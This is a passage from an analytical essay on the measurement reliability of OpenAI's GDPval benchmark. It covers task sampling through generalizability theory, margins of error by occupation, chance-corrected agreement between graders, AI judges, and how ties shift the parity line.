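Even if OpenAI's experts had covered every occupation in perfect proportion, the score would depend on which tasks they happened to write. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, is a way to measure this dependence. It estimates how much of the variation in test scores comes from the test-takers, the tasks, the graders and the combinations of these.

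The Navy's test for machinist's mates, who operate and maintain a ship's engines, is a good example. Each of 26 sailors carried out 11 tasks in an engine room, such as reading gauges, operating equipment and dealing with emergencies. Two retired machinist's mates watched every sailor and marked whether each step was done correctly. A sailor's score on a task was the proportion of steps done correctly.

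Some sailors were better than others overall, and some tasks were harder than others. But sailors also had individual strengths. According to the National Research Council's data, one of them completed 79% of the steps in one task and 60% in another, while a second sailor did roughly the reverse, with about 60% and 74%. A test made up of either task alone would have put them in the opposite order from a test made up of the other. Statisticians call this an interaction between person and task, and in the Navy's results it was larger than everything else combined:

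| Source of variation in scores | Variance (× 1,000) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between sailors overall | 6.26 | 14% |
| Differences in task difficulty | 9.70 | 22% |
| Sailors doing better on some tasks than on others | 25.84 | 60% |
| Examiners, including their interactions with sailors or tasks | 0.03 | less than 1% |
| Three-way interaction and remaining error | 1.46 | 3% |

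The test was meant to measure only the first row. To see how well it did, divide that variance by itself plus the error. Averaging over more tasks and examiners shrinks the error, so with 11 tasks and two examiners the coefficient is

6.26 / (6.26 + 25.84/11 + 1.46/22) ≈ 0.72

The National Research Council calls coefficients from 0.7 to 0.8 acceptable. With one task and one examiner, the coefficient drops to 0.19. Going from two examiners to one while keeping all 11 tasks makes almost no difference, but using 18 tasks would raise the coefficient to about 0.80. An organization with money for more testing should therefore spend it on adding tasks. The examiners hardly mattered because they had exact instructions on which steps to check, in a fixed order. GDPval's graders make a broader judgment and agree much less.

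The Marine Corps found the same pattern among 150 infantrymen at two camps. Interactions between marines and tasks accounted for 56% of the variance at Camp Lejeune and 54% at Camp Pendleton, and the examiners again accounted for almost none. With 35 tasks, the coefficients were 0.81 and 0.78. When the researchers tested marines again, the two sets of scores had a correlation of about 0.90 if the test was the same, but only 0.78 if it was a parallel version with other tasks.

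The choice of tasks doesn't always affect results this much. In *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements*, Shavelson (1991) explains the method with invented data on five soldiers who load a revolver, clear a stoppage and unload it. The soldiers who are quick at one task are quick at all three, and the interaction between soldier and task is zero. This is less likely in more varied jobs, and the occupations in GDPval are more varied than handling a revolver.

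Some members of the National Research Council's committee had expected 10 to 15 tasks to be far too few, but the military tests turned out better than they feared. The committee attributed this to the many separately scored steps in each task (12 to 49 in the Navy test), which meant that one task yielded a lot of information. It thought the pessimists would probably have been right if examiners had scored each task only as pass or fail. GDPval is closer to that case, because a grader scores a deliverable that took an expert hours to make as just a win, a tie or a loss.

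### Models in place of sailors

The same analysis works for AI models, with models in place of sailors. GDPval's results show signs of an interaction between models and tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 led on every type of deliverable except plain text, where GPT-5 was ahead. More plain-text tasks would have narrowed Claude's lead or possibly reversed it.

How much this matters depends on the claim. A hard set of tasks is fine for ranking models, because every model faces the same set. But a claim that a model matches professionals 84.9% of the time depends on the score itself, so differences in task difficulty also count as error. Including them reduces the coefficient in the Navy test from 0.72 to 0.65. GDPval compares the model with a human on the same task, which removes some of the problem but not all of it. In the original results, models won most often on tasks that took experts less than two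 hours, and their win rates declined steadily as tasks got longer. The headline rate therefore depends on the mix of short and long tasks.

The Navy's numbers don't carry over to AI models, which might be more or less consistent across tasks than sailors. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, argue that AI is less predictable than people. An employer can assume that adult applicants share basic abilities such as perceiving their surroundings, but AI systems vastly exceed people at some things and remain surprisingly limited at others. If so, task sampling matters even more for AI than for people. OpenAI had the data to check how consistent the models were, since it tested seven of them on the same 220 tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues published figures for agreement between graders, but no estimate of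 the variance due to tasks.

### The margin of error for an occupation

Without that estimate, it is still possible to calculate a rough margin of error. Suppose each task is simply a success or a failure for the model, and the model succeeds on half of them. The usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*)

where *n* is the number of tasks. For the 220 public tasks, this is about 7 percentage points in either direction. For the five tasks of a single occupation, it is about 44.

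| Score for | Tasks | Margin at a 50% score |
|---|---|---|
| All occupations, full set | 1,320 | ±3 points |
| All occupations, public set | 220 | ±7 points |
| One occupation, full set | 30 | ±18 points |
| A sector of five occupations, public set | 25 | ±20 points |
| One occupation, public set | 5 | ±44 points |

A score of 50% on the five nursing tasks is compatible with a true rate from 6% to 94%. The formula behind this range is crude for so few tasks, but a better one would not make five tasks informative. OpenAI would need about 96 tasks in an occupation to reduce the margin of error to 10 points.

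GDPval collects nine verdicts per task, which narrows the margin of error, but by less than nine independent verdicts would. If all 1,980 verdicts on a model were independent, the margin would be only about 2 points for the public set and about 15 for a single occupation. But a model suited to a particular spreadsheet task will tend to get several good verdicts on it, so the true margin for an occupation is between 15 and 44 points, and it is closer to 44 the more the verdict depends on the task. At a score of 84.9%, where there is less room for variation, the range for the public set is about 2 to 5 points.

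The overall score is therefore reasonably precise as an average over tasks like these, but the scores by occupation are close to useless on their own. Patwardhan and colleagues publish win rates for each occupation and note that some occupations have low rates for every model. All seven models did the same five tasks in each occupation, so their low scores are not seven independent confirmations. If an expert happened to write unusually hard tasks, every model would score badly. OpenAI could check for this by scoring models on other tasks from its private set, as the Marine Corps did with its parallel version.

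These margins are also valid only if the tasks are a random sample of the work, which they aren't. If experts tend to choose assignments that fit neatly into a few files, adding more tasks from the same experts would make the estimate of performance more precise for such assignments but wouldn't reduce the error from leaving out messier ones.

### Which occupations get benchmarks

GDPval looks much better next to its competitors. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 benchmarks with the US labor market. The benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks and test agents, which are AI systems that act step by step in an environment such as a web browser. They sampled from the larger benchmarks, had GPT-5 match 10,288 task instructions to lists of domains and skills derived from O*NET, and checked 90 of the results by hand. The model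 and two human annotators agreed about 90% of the time.

Most of the benchmark tasks were in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Management received 1.4% of the benchmark examples, although Wang and colleagues classified 88% of its work as digital. Legal work, which they found to be 70% digital, received 0.3%. The skills tested were just as lopsided, with getting information and working with computers dominating the benchmarks. Together, these skills represent less than 5% of employment when weighted by their importance in each job. Dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs, was largely absent. Wang and colleagues think convenience explains the pattern better than economic value does, because developers prefer tasks that are easy to state and check.

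Among the benchmarks compared, GDPval covered the most skills, at 58.5%, and tied with GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants, for the most domains, at 47.8%. The skill figure corresponds to 24 of O*NET's 41 work activities. OpenAI counted 26, so two separate classifications gave nearly the same answer. The domain figure is easier to misread because it counts broad job families, such as business and financial operations, and gives little indication of how many occupations within each family the benchmark includes. GDPval covers 11 of the 23 families, but its 44 occupations are about 4% of the 1,016 in the study.

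Together, the 43 benchmarks covered 85.4% of skills and 56.5% of domains. Wang and colleagues explain that a single task can use several general skills while belonging to one narrow occupation. GDPval can cover most work activities but few occupational tasks for the same reason. GPT-5 identified skills from the instructions, so a benchmark may count as covering a skill that its scoring never tests.

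Some developers don't think a benchmark should mirror the economy. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, law and quantitative trading. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to select fields by their share of GDP or by O*NET's categories. They argue that AI's impact is uneven, that many ordinary tasks aren't worth the price of the best models, and that a benchmark for those models should concentrate on the work where they will matter most. They deliberately left out government and real estate. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 19.3%.

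This is a legitimate choice of target, because content validity requires only that the tasks fit the claim. Readers can't infer from a low GDPx score how well AI handles a concierge's documents, or from a high GDPval score how well it designs chips. Both names suggest a measure of AI's economic value, but models can score 85% on GDPval and 19% on GDPx because the benchmarks differ in fields, task difficulty and scoring methods. Even within GDPx, Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking that drops three fields where safety filters block some requests and gives partial credit in law and finance. They consider either ranking defensible.

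Prunty and colleagues looked at the capabilities that work requires instead of sampling an occupation's tasks. They asked 410 employees in six occupational domains to rate how important 18 basic capabilities, such as kinds of memory and social understanding, were for their own work. Separately, they used existing benchmark results to estimate how strong six AI systems were in each capability, then combined these estimates with the employees' ratings. The ratings are a form of job analysis, and employees don't need to repeat them for every new model because the demands of a job change more slowly than AI models do.

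A work sample is meant to reduce what Smith called the "inferential leap" from test to job. A capability profile makes that leap bigger again because it adds assumptions by treating benchmark results as signs of underlying abilities. The ratings also show how much a capability matters for a job but not what level the job requires, so a system could match the profile well and still fall short. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the results to decide which tasks are worth a pilot, just as an aptitude test can produce a shortlist of applicants who still have to get through a probation period.

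## How far graders agree and what disagreement does to a score

When the Navy tested its machinist's mates, two examiners watched each sailor and marked the same steps, and the score hardly depended on which examiner gave it. GDPval's graders have a harder job. Each one compares two finished deliverables, weighs everything from the arithmetic to the layout, and gives a single verdict. Two experts from the same occupation often disagree.

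### What 71% agreement means

To measure the disagreement, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a number: 1 if the grader preferred the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. If two graders give a deliverable the scores *H*₁ and *H*₂, their agreement is

1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|

Two graders score 1 for agreement when they give the same verdict, 0.5 when one gives a win and the other a tie, and 0 when one gives a win and the other a loss. Agreement averaged 70.8% between pairs of human graders and 65.7% between human graders and OpenAI's automated grader.

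Both figures look better than they are, because two people who knew nothing about the work would also agree much of the time. If each tosses a coin to choose between a win and a loss, they agree in half of all cases. The usual correction subtracts the agreement expected by chance, then divides by the largest possible improvement over chance:

(0.708 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.42

On this scale, 0 is no better than coin tosses and 1 is perfect agreement. The automated grader scores 0.31. Patwardhan and colleagues describe it as within 5% of human agreement, and the raw gap is five percentage points. But after the correction for chance, its score is only three quarters of the human one.

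Ties complicate the baseline. Suppose two graders hand out wins, ties and losses at random, in the proportions *W*, *T* and *L*. Their expected agreement is

1 − 2*WL* − *T*(1 − *T*)

| Verdicts given at random | Wins | Ties | Losses | Chance agreement | 70.8% after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.42 |
| In GPT-5's proportions | 35.5% | 3% | 61% | 53% | 0.37 |
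| In GPT-5.2 Thinking's proportions | 50% | 21% | 29% | 54% | 0.36 |
| Equal thirds | 33% | 33% | 33% | 56% | 0.34 |

The baseline is never lower than 50% when both graders use the same proportions, so 0.42 is the most favorable reading of OpenAI's figure.

The true value is probably lower, because 70.8% is an average over models of very different strength. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons. Ignoring ties, two graders who gave it wins at random at that rate would agree 78% of the time, because both would usually choose the human's work. Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the weaker models, which they attribute to graders telling the deliverables apart more easily and being less likely to prefer the model's. The second reason raises chance agreement and is not evidence of the graders' skill. For five of the seven models (GPT-4o, o4-mini, o3, GPT-5 and Claude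 Opus 4.1), chance agreement averages about 59%, which would lower the corrected figure to roughly 0.29.

All of this concerns models released in 2025 or earlier. The 2026 version of the paper repeats the two agreement figures, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published newer ones. The old figures can't be assumed to apply to GPT-5.5. At a score of 84.9% with no ties, two graders choosing the model at random at that rate would agree 74% of the time, so 71% agreement would be worse than chance. With as many ties as GPT-5.2 Thinking had, chance agreement would be about 64%.

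### Why there is no kappa

Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are standard measures of agreement that correct for chance. Patwardhan and colleagues call them "less directly applicable here" because their graders' scores are ordinal, with a tie between a loss and a win.

This is a good reason to avoid the plain versions of kappa, which treat a win and a tie as just as much of a disagreement as a win and a loss. But weighted kappa, which is made for ordinal scores, gives partial credit for near misses. With three evenly spaced verdicts, its simplest version gives half credit when two graders choose adjacent ones, as OpenAI's formula does. The researchers had therefore already computed the observed agreement for a weighted kappa and needed only the agreement expected by chance.

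The paper's objection doesn't apply to Krippendorff's alpha, one of the three measures it names. Weighted kappa assumes that the same two people grade everything, whereas GDPval's graders change from one occupation to the next, which alpha allows. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the verdicts were shuffled among the deliverables. It also allows for ordinal scores and missing grades. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, recommends alpha when the number of graders varies.

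Many other AI evaluations, like OpenAI's, report no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Caban surveyed 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents and found that 26 reported none. He picked the papers to illustrate different practices, so the share may not hold across the field. His coding seems fairly reliable, since he and three language models classified the papers independently and reached an alpha of 0.83 on this question.

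A team at Google DeepMind has since shown that correcting for chance agreement takes little extra work. In *MKA*, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark of 200 professional tasks that depend on images such as blueprints and X-rays. They used GDPval's agreement formula to compare an AI grader with human experts. The experts and the AI grader each passed about 70% of the criteria, so they would have agreed by chance 57.6% of the time. They actually agreed 96.2% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.91.

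Convention partly determines how high the figure should be. On a common scale from behavioral science, anything above 0.41 counts as "moderate", so GDPval's 0.42 barely qualifies. Caban thinks AI evaluation need not follow this scale. He proposes an alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and bias, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system is deployed. The first threshold comes from Krippendorff and the other two are Caban's own. The figure for a single GDPval grader is well below all three.

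### Supervisors and assessors

Personnel psychologists usually report agreement as a correlation between two raters, on which 0 already means no relation. The right GDPval figure to set beside theirs is therefore 0.42 or less, and not 71%. (If graders give only wins and losses, in equal numbers, the chance-corrected figure and the correlation are identical.)

Supervisor ratings are the obvious comparison because they are the most common measure of job performance. *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability* cites three earlier studies that put the correlation between supervisors rating the same worker at about 0.52. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) combined 132 samples, using a method that keeps a few large studies from dominating the result, and found an average correlation of 0.65. The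 correlation was 0.68 for nonmanagerial positions and 0.57 for managerial ones, so the meta-analysis recommends against using a single overall figure. The same advice would suit GDPval, because its graders may well agree more about spreadsheets than about editorials.

Raters in work-sample tests can agree much more closely. Smith describes a 1977 study by Schmidt and colleagues in which apprentices in the metal trades machined a workpiece. Two raters' scores correlated at 0.95 for how closely the piece kept to its tolerances and 0.89 for its finish. In 1979 Cascio and Phillips reported average correlations from 0.87 to 0.93 across 21 work-sample tests. They had trained the raters systematically and defined the performance standards clearly.

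Agreement between raters is less consistent for exercises of the kind used in assessment centers, where employers observe candidates in simulated work situations. In a 1974 study by Petty, groups of four student cadets planned an attack, and two senior cadets rated each member with a 14-item behavioral checklist. The correlations between raters in two sessions were 0.74 and 0.65 for how far a cadet gave the group structure, but only 0.54 and 0.23 for consideration toward others, even though the raters watched the same discussion and used the same checklist.

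| What the raters judged | Correlation between two raters |
|---|---|
| A machined workpiece | 0.89 to 0.95 |
| 21 work samples, with trained raters and defined standards | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Employees in nonmanagerial jobs | 0.68 |
| Employees in managerial jobs | 0.57 |
| Behavior in a group discussion | 0.23 to 0.74 |
| GDPval deliverables against a human's (chance-corrected agreement) | about 0.29 to 0.42 |

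Training may not explain the difference between the second row and the fifth, because the studies also differ in what people were rating. A gauge can show whether a part is within tolerance, but no similar instrument measures consideration. Cascio and Phillips changed the training, the standards and the content of the tests together, so we can't tell from their result how much each contributed.

The form that raters fill in also affects the score. Smith distinguishes global ratings ("performs very well") from recording forms, which tie each point on the scale to examples of good and poor behavior, and from checklists, where the rater only notes what happened. Brugnoli and colleagues tested the first two in 1979 by showing 56 white mechanics videotapes of a black and a white applicant. They found racial bias only when the mechanics gave a global rating of a task irrelevant to the job.

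A GDPval verdict is a global rating, although it concerns relevant work. Patwardhan and colleagues report that the experts who wrote tasks had live training calls on grading standards and common errors, and that graders also had paid training time. But they describe giving the detailed scoring guides only to the automated grader. Human graders had to decide how to weigh a broken chart against a wrong total.

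GDPval's position at the bottom of the table still slightly understates how much its graders agree. Supervisors can record small differences in their ratings, while a GDPval grader records a win whether they slightly prefer one report or find it far superior. Losing that detail lowers the correlation. If graders' underlying opinions follow a normal distribution and the graders reduce them to wins and losses, 70.8% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.61 between the opinions. By that estimate, GDPval's experts agree with each other roughly as much as supervisors do. OpenAI could recover some of the lost information by asking graders how strongly they prefer one deliverable over the other.

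### What extra graders add

An employer who doubts one assessor's judgment can ask several and take the average. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much this helps. If one grader has reliability *r*, the average of *k* graders has

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

GDPval uses three graders per deliverable, so the most favorable figure of 0.42 becomes

(3 × 0.42) / (1 + 2 × 0.42) ≈ 0.68

If the correlation between two single graders is 0.42, the average grades from three experts would have a correlation of about 0.68 with those from another three experts grading the same deliverables. If the correlation between single graders is 0.29, the correlation between the averages would be 0.55. Starting from 0.42, OpenAI would need to average six graders to reach 0.80.

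Each comparison takes an expert more than an hour, and OpenAI paid at least $40 an hour. At that minimum, the 1,980 verdicts on one model cost about $79,000, and using six graders would double the cost. The extra graders would give more confidence in the grade of a particular deliverable, but they would not reduce the error due to which tasks happened to be selected, which was the larger problem in the military's tests described in the previous section.

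The Spearman-Brown formula also assumes that graders make independent errors. When graders share a preference unrelated to quality, it raises their agreement, and the formula counts it as part of the true score.

### What random error does to a win rate

Random grading mistakes move a model's overall rate toward 50%, and collecting nearly 2,000 verdicts per model doesn't correct this. The large number of verdicts does make the rate stable, so it would barely change if OpenAI hired other graders.

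Suppose that one deliverable in each pair really is better and that every grader picks it with the same probability *q*. Two graders agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.708

The solution is *q* ≈ 0.82, meaning that each grader gets about one comparison in five wrong. Now take a model whose deliverables are truly better in 25% of cases. It keeps 82% of those wins and also gains 18% of the comparisons it should have lost:

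0.25 × 0.82 + 0.75 × 0.18 ≈ 0.34

| True win rate | Rate from single verdicts | Rate from majority votes of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 17% |
| 25% | 34% | 29% |
| 40% | 44% | 42% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 66% | 71% |
| 90% | 76% | 83% |

Errors of this kind can flip a single verdict, but they can't move a model's score from below 50% to above it, except by sampling luck. They make a model that is clearly worse or clearly better than the experts look closer to them than it is. By this calculation, GPT-5's 39% would correspond to a true rate of about 33%, while Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% would hardly change.

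Hiring three graders does not reduce this distortion in the published score, because OpenAI counts each verdict separately. A score based on majority votes would be more accurate, since a majority of three such graders would be right about 92% of the time. OpenAI could calculate it from the verdicts it already has.

The calculation is too simple for very weak models. If graders are right 82% of the time, no model could score below 18%, yet GPT-4o scored 12.5%. Graders must have been more accurate than that when judging GPT-4o, which fits the finding that they agreed more about weak models. Some disagreement may also not be error, because two competent clients can want different things from the same report, in which case there is no single better document.

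For GPT-5, though, the share of losses reversed on review is close to what grader disagreement would predict. Experts who reviewed its losses preferred its deliverable in 23% of ratings. Graders agree in 70.8% of cases and give few ties, so they disagree in 29% of cases, and in half of these the first grader records a loss and the second a win. That is about 15% of all comparisons, or 24% of GPT-5's losses. Patwardhan and colleagues also note that the 23% roughly matches the level of agreement between graders.

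By the same reasoning, a second grader would overturn about 37% of GPT-5's *wins*, but the paper reports no such review. Correcting only the losses would raise GPT-5's rate from 39% to 53% and make it appear to beat the experts, but this would remove only the errors that counted against it.

### Ties and shared errors

Random error can't push a model's win rate past 50% if there are no ties or each tie counts as half a win. But OpenAI's win-or-tie rate counts each tie as a full win for the model, so graders who chose at random among win, tie and loss would give every model a score of 67%.

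A model whose work is worse than the expert's in 60% of comparisons and better in the rest can still get a win-or-tie rate of 60%. This happens if graders declare a tie in a third of all cases because they are unsure or tired, and otherwise judge correctly. The model then wins 27% and ties 33%. If ties count as half, as they do in OpenAI's own agreement formula, it scores 43%, which is below parity. Counting ties as half also lowers GPT-5.2 Thinking's score from 70.9% to about 60%, which still puts it ahead of the experts, but by a smaller margin.

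Errors that all graders share are harder to deal with. If a model's work is better in 40% of cases, but its polished formatting leads every grader to prefer it in a fifth of the others, its measured win rate is 52%. The graders agree perfectly, so kappa is 1, and adding a hundred more graders like them would not change the verdicts.

Smith describes a 1974 laboratory study that shows how large a bias can be even when the work is easy to measure. Hamner and colleagues had students act as managers and rate people stocking a grocery shelf, some of whom stocked 48 cans in three minutes and others 24. Performance accounted for 30% of the variation in ratings, and the sex and race of the workers and raters accounted for another 23%. The students gave women higher ratings. Averaging over more students with the same tendency would have made the ratings more reliable without removing this bias. Caban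 makes the general point about AI evaluation that agreement among graders does not correct a distorted signal.

An agreement rate, whether 71% or 99%, doesn't show whether graders share a preference. Finding out requires comparing their grades with something outside the panel, such as whether the client could use the report or whether its forecast came true. The next section covers preferences that graders might share.

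### When models do the grading

Human grading is slow and expensive, so most newer benchmarks use a model instead. OpenAI built its automated grader on GPT-5, and it agreed with the human experts 65.7% of the time, averaged over three runs. If its errors are independent of the experts', it picks the better deliverable about 74% of the time, compared with 82% for a human. It agreed with the experts less often on OpenAI's own stronger models, which are among the models whose scores attract the most attention. Patwardhan and colleagues link the lower agreement to evidence that models favor their own output, discussed in the next section.

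The 65.7% also leaves out 12 of the 220 public tasks because the grader could not handle them reliably. It has no internet access, so it can't judge a task that involves finding music online. It runs only Python, lacks some fonts, and has trouble with sounds other than speech. Three of the 12 tasks came from software developers, who have five in the public set, so the grader can reliably score only two tasks from an occupation whose workers earn a total of $239 billion a year in the United States.

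AI graders agree with experts much more often when the questions are narrower. Singh and colleagues replaced the choice between two deliverables with an average of 71 pass-or-fail criteria per task, most of them about specific facts, values or formatting rules. Three experts graded one deliverable for each of 50 tasks without knowing which model had produced it. They agreed with each other on 99.8% of the criteria. The AI grader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, agreed with them on 96.2%, even though it had not seen the input files. Its total scores for each task had a correlation of 0.97 with the experts' scores.

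The remaining errors lean toward leniency. GPT-6 Luna passed 7.1% of the criteria that most experts had failed, and failed 2.1% of those they had passed. A model that truly met half of the criteria would therefore score about 52.5%, and one that met 90% would score about 89%. The effect is small, but adding more criteria would not reduce it. The study covered only the more heavily weighted criteria and excluded some easy ones, so the researchers warn that agreement may differ for minor formatting checks.

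A detailed checklist makes graders consistent because the experts who wrote it have already made most of the judgments, and graders only check whether each item is there. But graders could apply GDPval's 54-point guide for the grants manager's task with perfect agreement and still all overlook the requirement it leaves out.

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark of 615 questions from business school cases, such as whether a hospital should promote an excellent but uncooperative doctor. For a subset of the questions, three trained annotators each wrote their own scoring guide and graded the answers before seeing the automatic guide or score. The researchers then checked whether the automatic scores rose and fell with the annotators' grades. This is a harder test for an AI grader than MKA's, because the annotators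 could disagree with it about what a good answer should contain. MKA's experts all worked from the same list of criteria, so their figures could not show that kind of disagreement.

Averages can also make a model grader look better than the people it replaces. *SteuerLLM* (2026) tested language models on German tax law. Two of the three human evaluators agreed moderately with each other, and the third hardly agreed with either. Yet the AI grader's scores closely tracked the average of the humans' scores, with a Kendall's tau (another rank correlation) of 0.72 over 59 statements. We would expect this from Spearman-Brown, since an average contains less random error than one person's scores. But the sample is small, and the rank correlation would be just as high if the AI scored every answer five points too high. Such a grader may therefore rank tax models well enough but still misjudge how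 many answers are acceptable.

GDPval-AA, which compares models only with each other, began with a single AI judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*. The current version uses a panel of judges. *WorkFactory*, a 2026 paper on training AI agents for office work, estimated GDPval-AA ratings with its own AI judge. The 95% interval for its best model ran from 1,594 to 1,631. For a very small model, Qwen3.5-4B, it ran from 363 to 792, perhaps because a model that loses almost every comparison provides little evidence of how far behind it is. These intervals come from resampling the tasks, so they reflect which tasks the benchmark contains and could be very narrow even if the judge had a consistent bias.

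A benchmark with a panel of judges may use only one of them for each verdict. In AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis' benchmark of office projects, each panel consists of three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but only one decides any given comparison. The company writes in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* that panels reduce bias toward submissions from the judge's own model or family. Rotation does this by spreading each judge's preferences over many comparisons, but it doesn't make an individual verdict more reliable, as three votes would. In Harvey LAB-AA, its benchmark of legal work, the company uses all three judges on each task.

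The latest version of AA-Briefcase also estimates the quality of each judge and uses that estimate in calculating the ratings. This is a sensible way to handle random error, because it gives erratic judges less influence. But Artificial Analysis fits the estimates to past AA-Briefcase judgments, which also came from AI judges. If all three models prefer long reports, the one that prefers them most consistently could be rated the best judge.

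## What a preference between two deliverables measures

A GDPval grader decides which of two documents better fulfills the request, which is a relative judgment. A client or boss usually needs to decide whether a document is good enough to use, which is an absolute judgment. A report can lose to an excellent one and still be usable, or beat a poor one and still contain an error that leads to a lawsuit.

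### The case for comparing

Most research on job performance has used absolute ratings, such as a mark from 1 to 5 for quality of work. Jelley (2016) cites an estimate in *Working With Social Comparisons in the Appraisal and Management of Performance* that comparative formats appear in less than 4% of the published research on performance ratings. Goffin and Olson (2011) argue in *Is It All Relative?* that this neglect is a mistake. They reviewed research in industrial, social and personality psychology that had tried both formats and found that comparative ratings were generally more valid.

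Relative ratings can track measurable results much more closely than absolute ones. *The relationship between supervisory ratings and results-oriented measures of performance* (Heneman, 1986) combined 23 studies that compared supervisors' ratings with measurable results. After statistical corrections, the average correlation was 0.66 for relative ratings and 0.21 for absolute ones. With so few studies, the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but it favors OpenAI's choice of a relative format. One likely reason for the gap is that supervisors disagree about what a 4 out of 5 means. A lenient supervisor can give everyone high marks, but can't favor both employees when comparing two.

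Heneman also found a higher correlation when supervisors' scores combined several separate ratings than when supervisors gave one overall rating. GDPval's verdicts have the advantage of being relative, but each is a single overall judgment.

Researchers in education disagree about whether comparing improves people's judgment. In comparative judgement, examiners pick the better essay in each pair, and a statistical model turns their choices into a score for each essay. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018), studied 150 essays from an English exam. One group of examiners had compared the essays in pairs, and 17 others had marked each one in the ordinary way. Scores from the comparisons predicted the students' results in other English assessments better than one examiner's raw marks did.

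Then Benton and Gallacher made artificial comparisons from the ordinary marks by counting the essay an examiner had marked higher as the winner. These predicted the other results about as well as the real comparisons. The advantage therefore came from collecting many judgments and adjusting for lenient and severe examiners, and putting two essays side by side added nothing. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (2022) also criticizes advocates of the method for treating the psychology behind it superficially.

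Both sets of findings may be right. An exam board that has 17 marks for every essay can correct for a lenient examiner, but a company usually has one supervisor per employee and can't tell a lenient supervisor from a good team. GDPval's graders are in a similar position to the supervisors, since the people who judge nurses' documents don't judge accountants'. Asking graders which deliverable they prefer, rather than asking for a score, is a sensible way to avoid having a different scoring standard for each of the 44 occupations.

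However, GDPval makes far fewer comparisons per item than these methods normally do. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) analyzed 101 datasets in *Comparative judgement as a research tool* and found that about ten comparisons per item are generally enough. An earlier guideline they cite recommends 10 to 14 for a reliability of 0.70 and 26 to 37 for 0.90. Assessors in those studies compare each item with a variety of others, whereas each GDPval deliverable gets only three comparisons, all with the same human document. Averaging over 660 deliverables makes up for this in a model's overall score, but not in the verdict on any single deliverable.

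### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison of two documents, such as legal briefs, always produces an answer, even if both are useless. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, the three leading models have ratings of 1,866, 1,857 and 1,856, but all three could produce work that no company would use.

People's judgments also depend on what they are comparing. *How are personality judgments made?* reports five experiments in which participants rated the same person differently depending on who else was in the group. In simulated workplace decisions, the comparison group also changed the bonuses they gave and the people they hired. The effect appeared both on a seven-point scale and in yes-or-no choices. Asking graders whether a deliverable is fit for use would therefore not remove the influence of the document next to it. Graders would have to see the deliverable alone or alongside a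 variety of others.

A preference also doesn't measure how much better one deliverable is than the other. Statistical models can turn preferences into distances on a scale, as Elo ratings do, but these distances depend on how often one item wins, not on how much better it is. If two balance sheets are identical except that one has a crooked title, and every grader prefers the straight one, it wins 100% of the time. If instead one has a wrong total that half the graders notice, and the other half choose at random, the correct one wins only 75% of the time, although the difference matters far more to the company.

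### Where parity lies when there are ties

A model can have a win-or-tie rate of 50% without equaling the professional. Suppose graders compare 100 pairs of deliverables and record 35 wins for the model, 15 ties and 50 losses. The model's win-or-tie rate is 50%, but by the same rule the professional's is 65%, from 50 wins and 15 ties.

The two sides are equal when the model wins as often as it loses, which puts its win-or-tie rate at 50% plus half the share of ties.

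| | Wins | Ties | Losses | Model's win-or-tie rate | Human's win-or-tie rate | Rate needed for parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 35% | 15% | 50% | 50% | 65% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 3% | 61% | 39% | 64.5% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 50% | 21% | 29% | 71% | 50% | 61% |

On their conference poster, Patwardhan and colleagues call 50% the "parity line" and report that several newer models are above it. That label would be correct if graders never gave ties. With as many ties as GPT-5.2 Thinking had, a model could score 55% by winning 34 comparisons in 100 and tying 21, while losing 45.

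It is reasonable to count ties, because an employer who wants to know whether AI can do a task as well as a professional should regard a tie as a success. OpenAI also labels the result accurately, as "wins or ties." But that rate should be compared with the professionals' own rate of wins or ties, not with 50%. The best recent models are still ahead on that comparison. GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons, so the experts won 15.1%, and they would have won as often as the model only if about 70% of the comparisons were ties.

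According to Epoch AI, the public GDPval leaderboard reports both the win rate and the combined rate of wins and ties. Readers need both numbers to find the point of parity, so they can't find it from product announcements that give only the combined rate.

### One expert as the yardstick

Goffin and Olson define comparative ratings as ones that judge a person against other individuals or groups. Employers generally want a comparison with a group, because they need to know how an applicant would compare with the other people they could hire. GDPval instead provides a comparison with one individual on each task.

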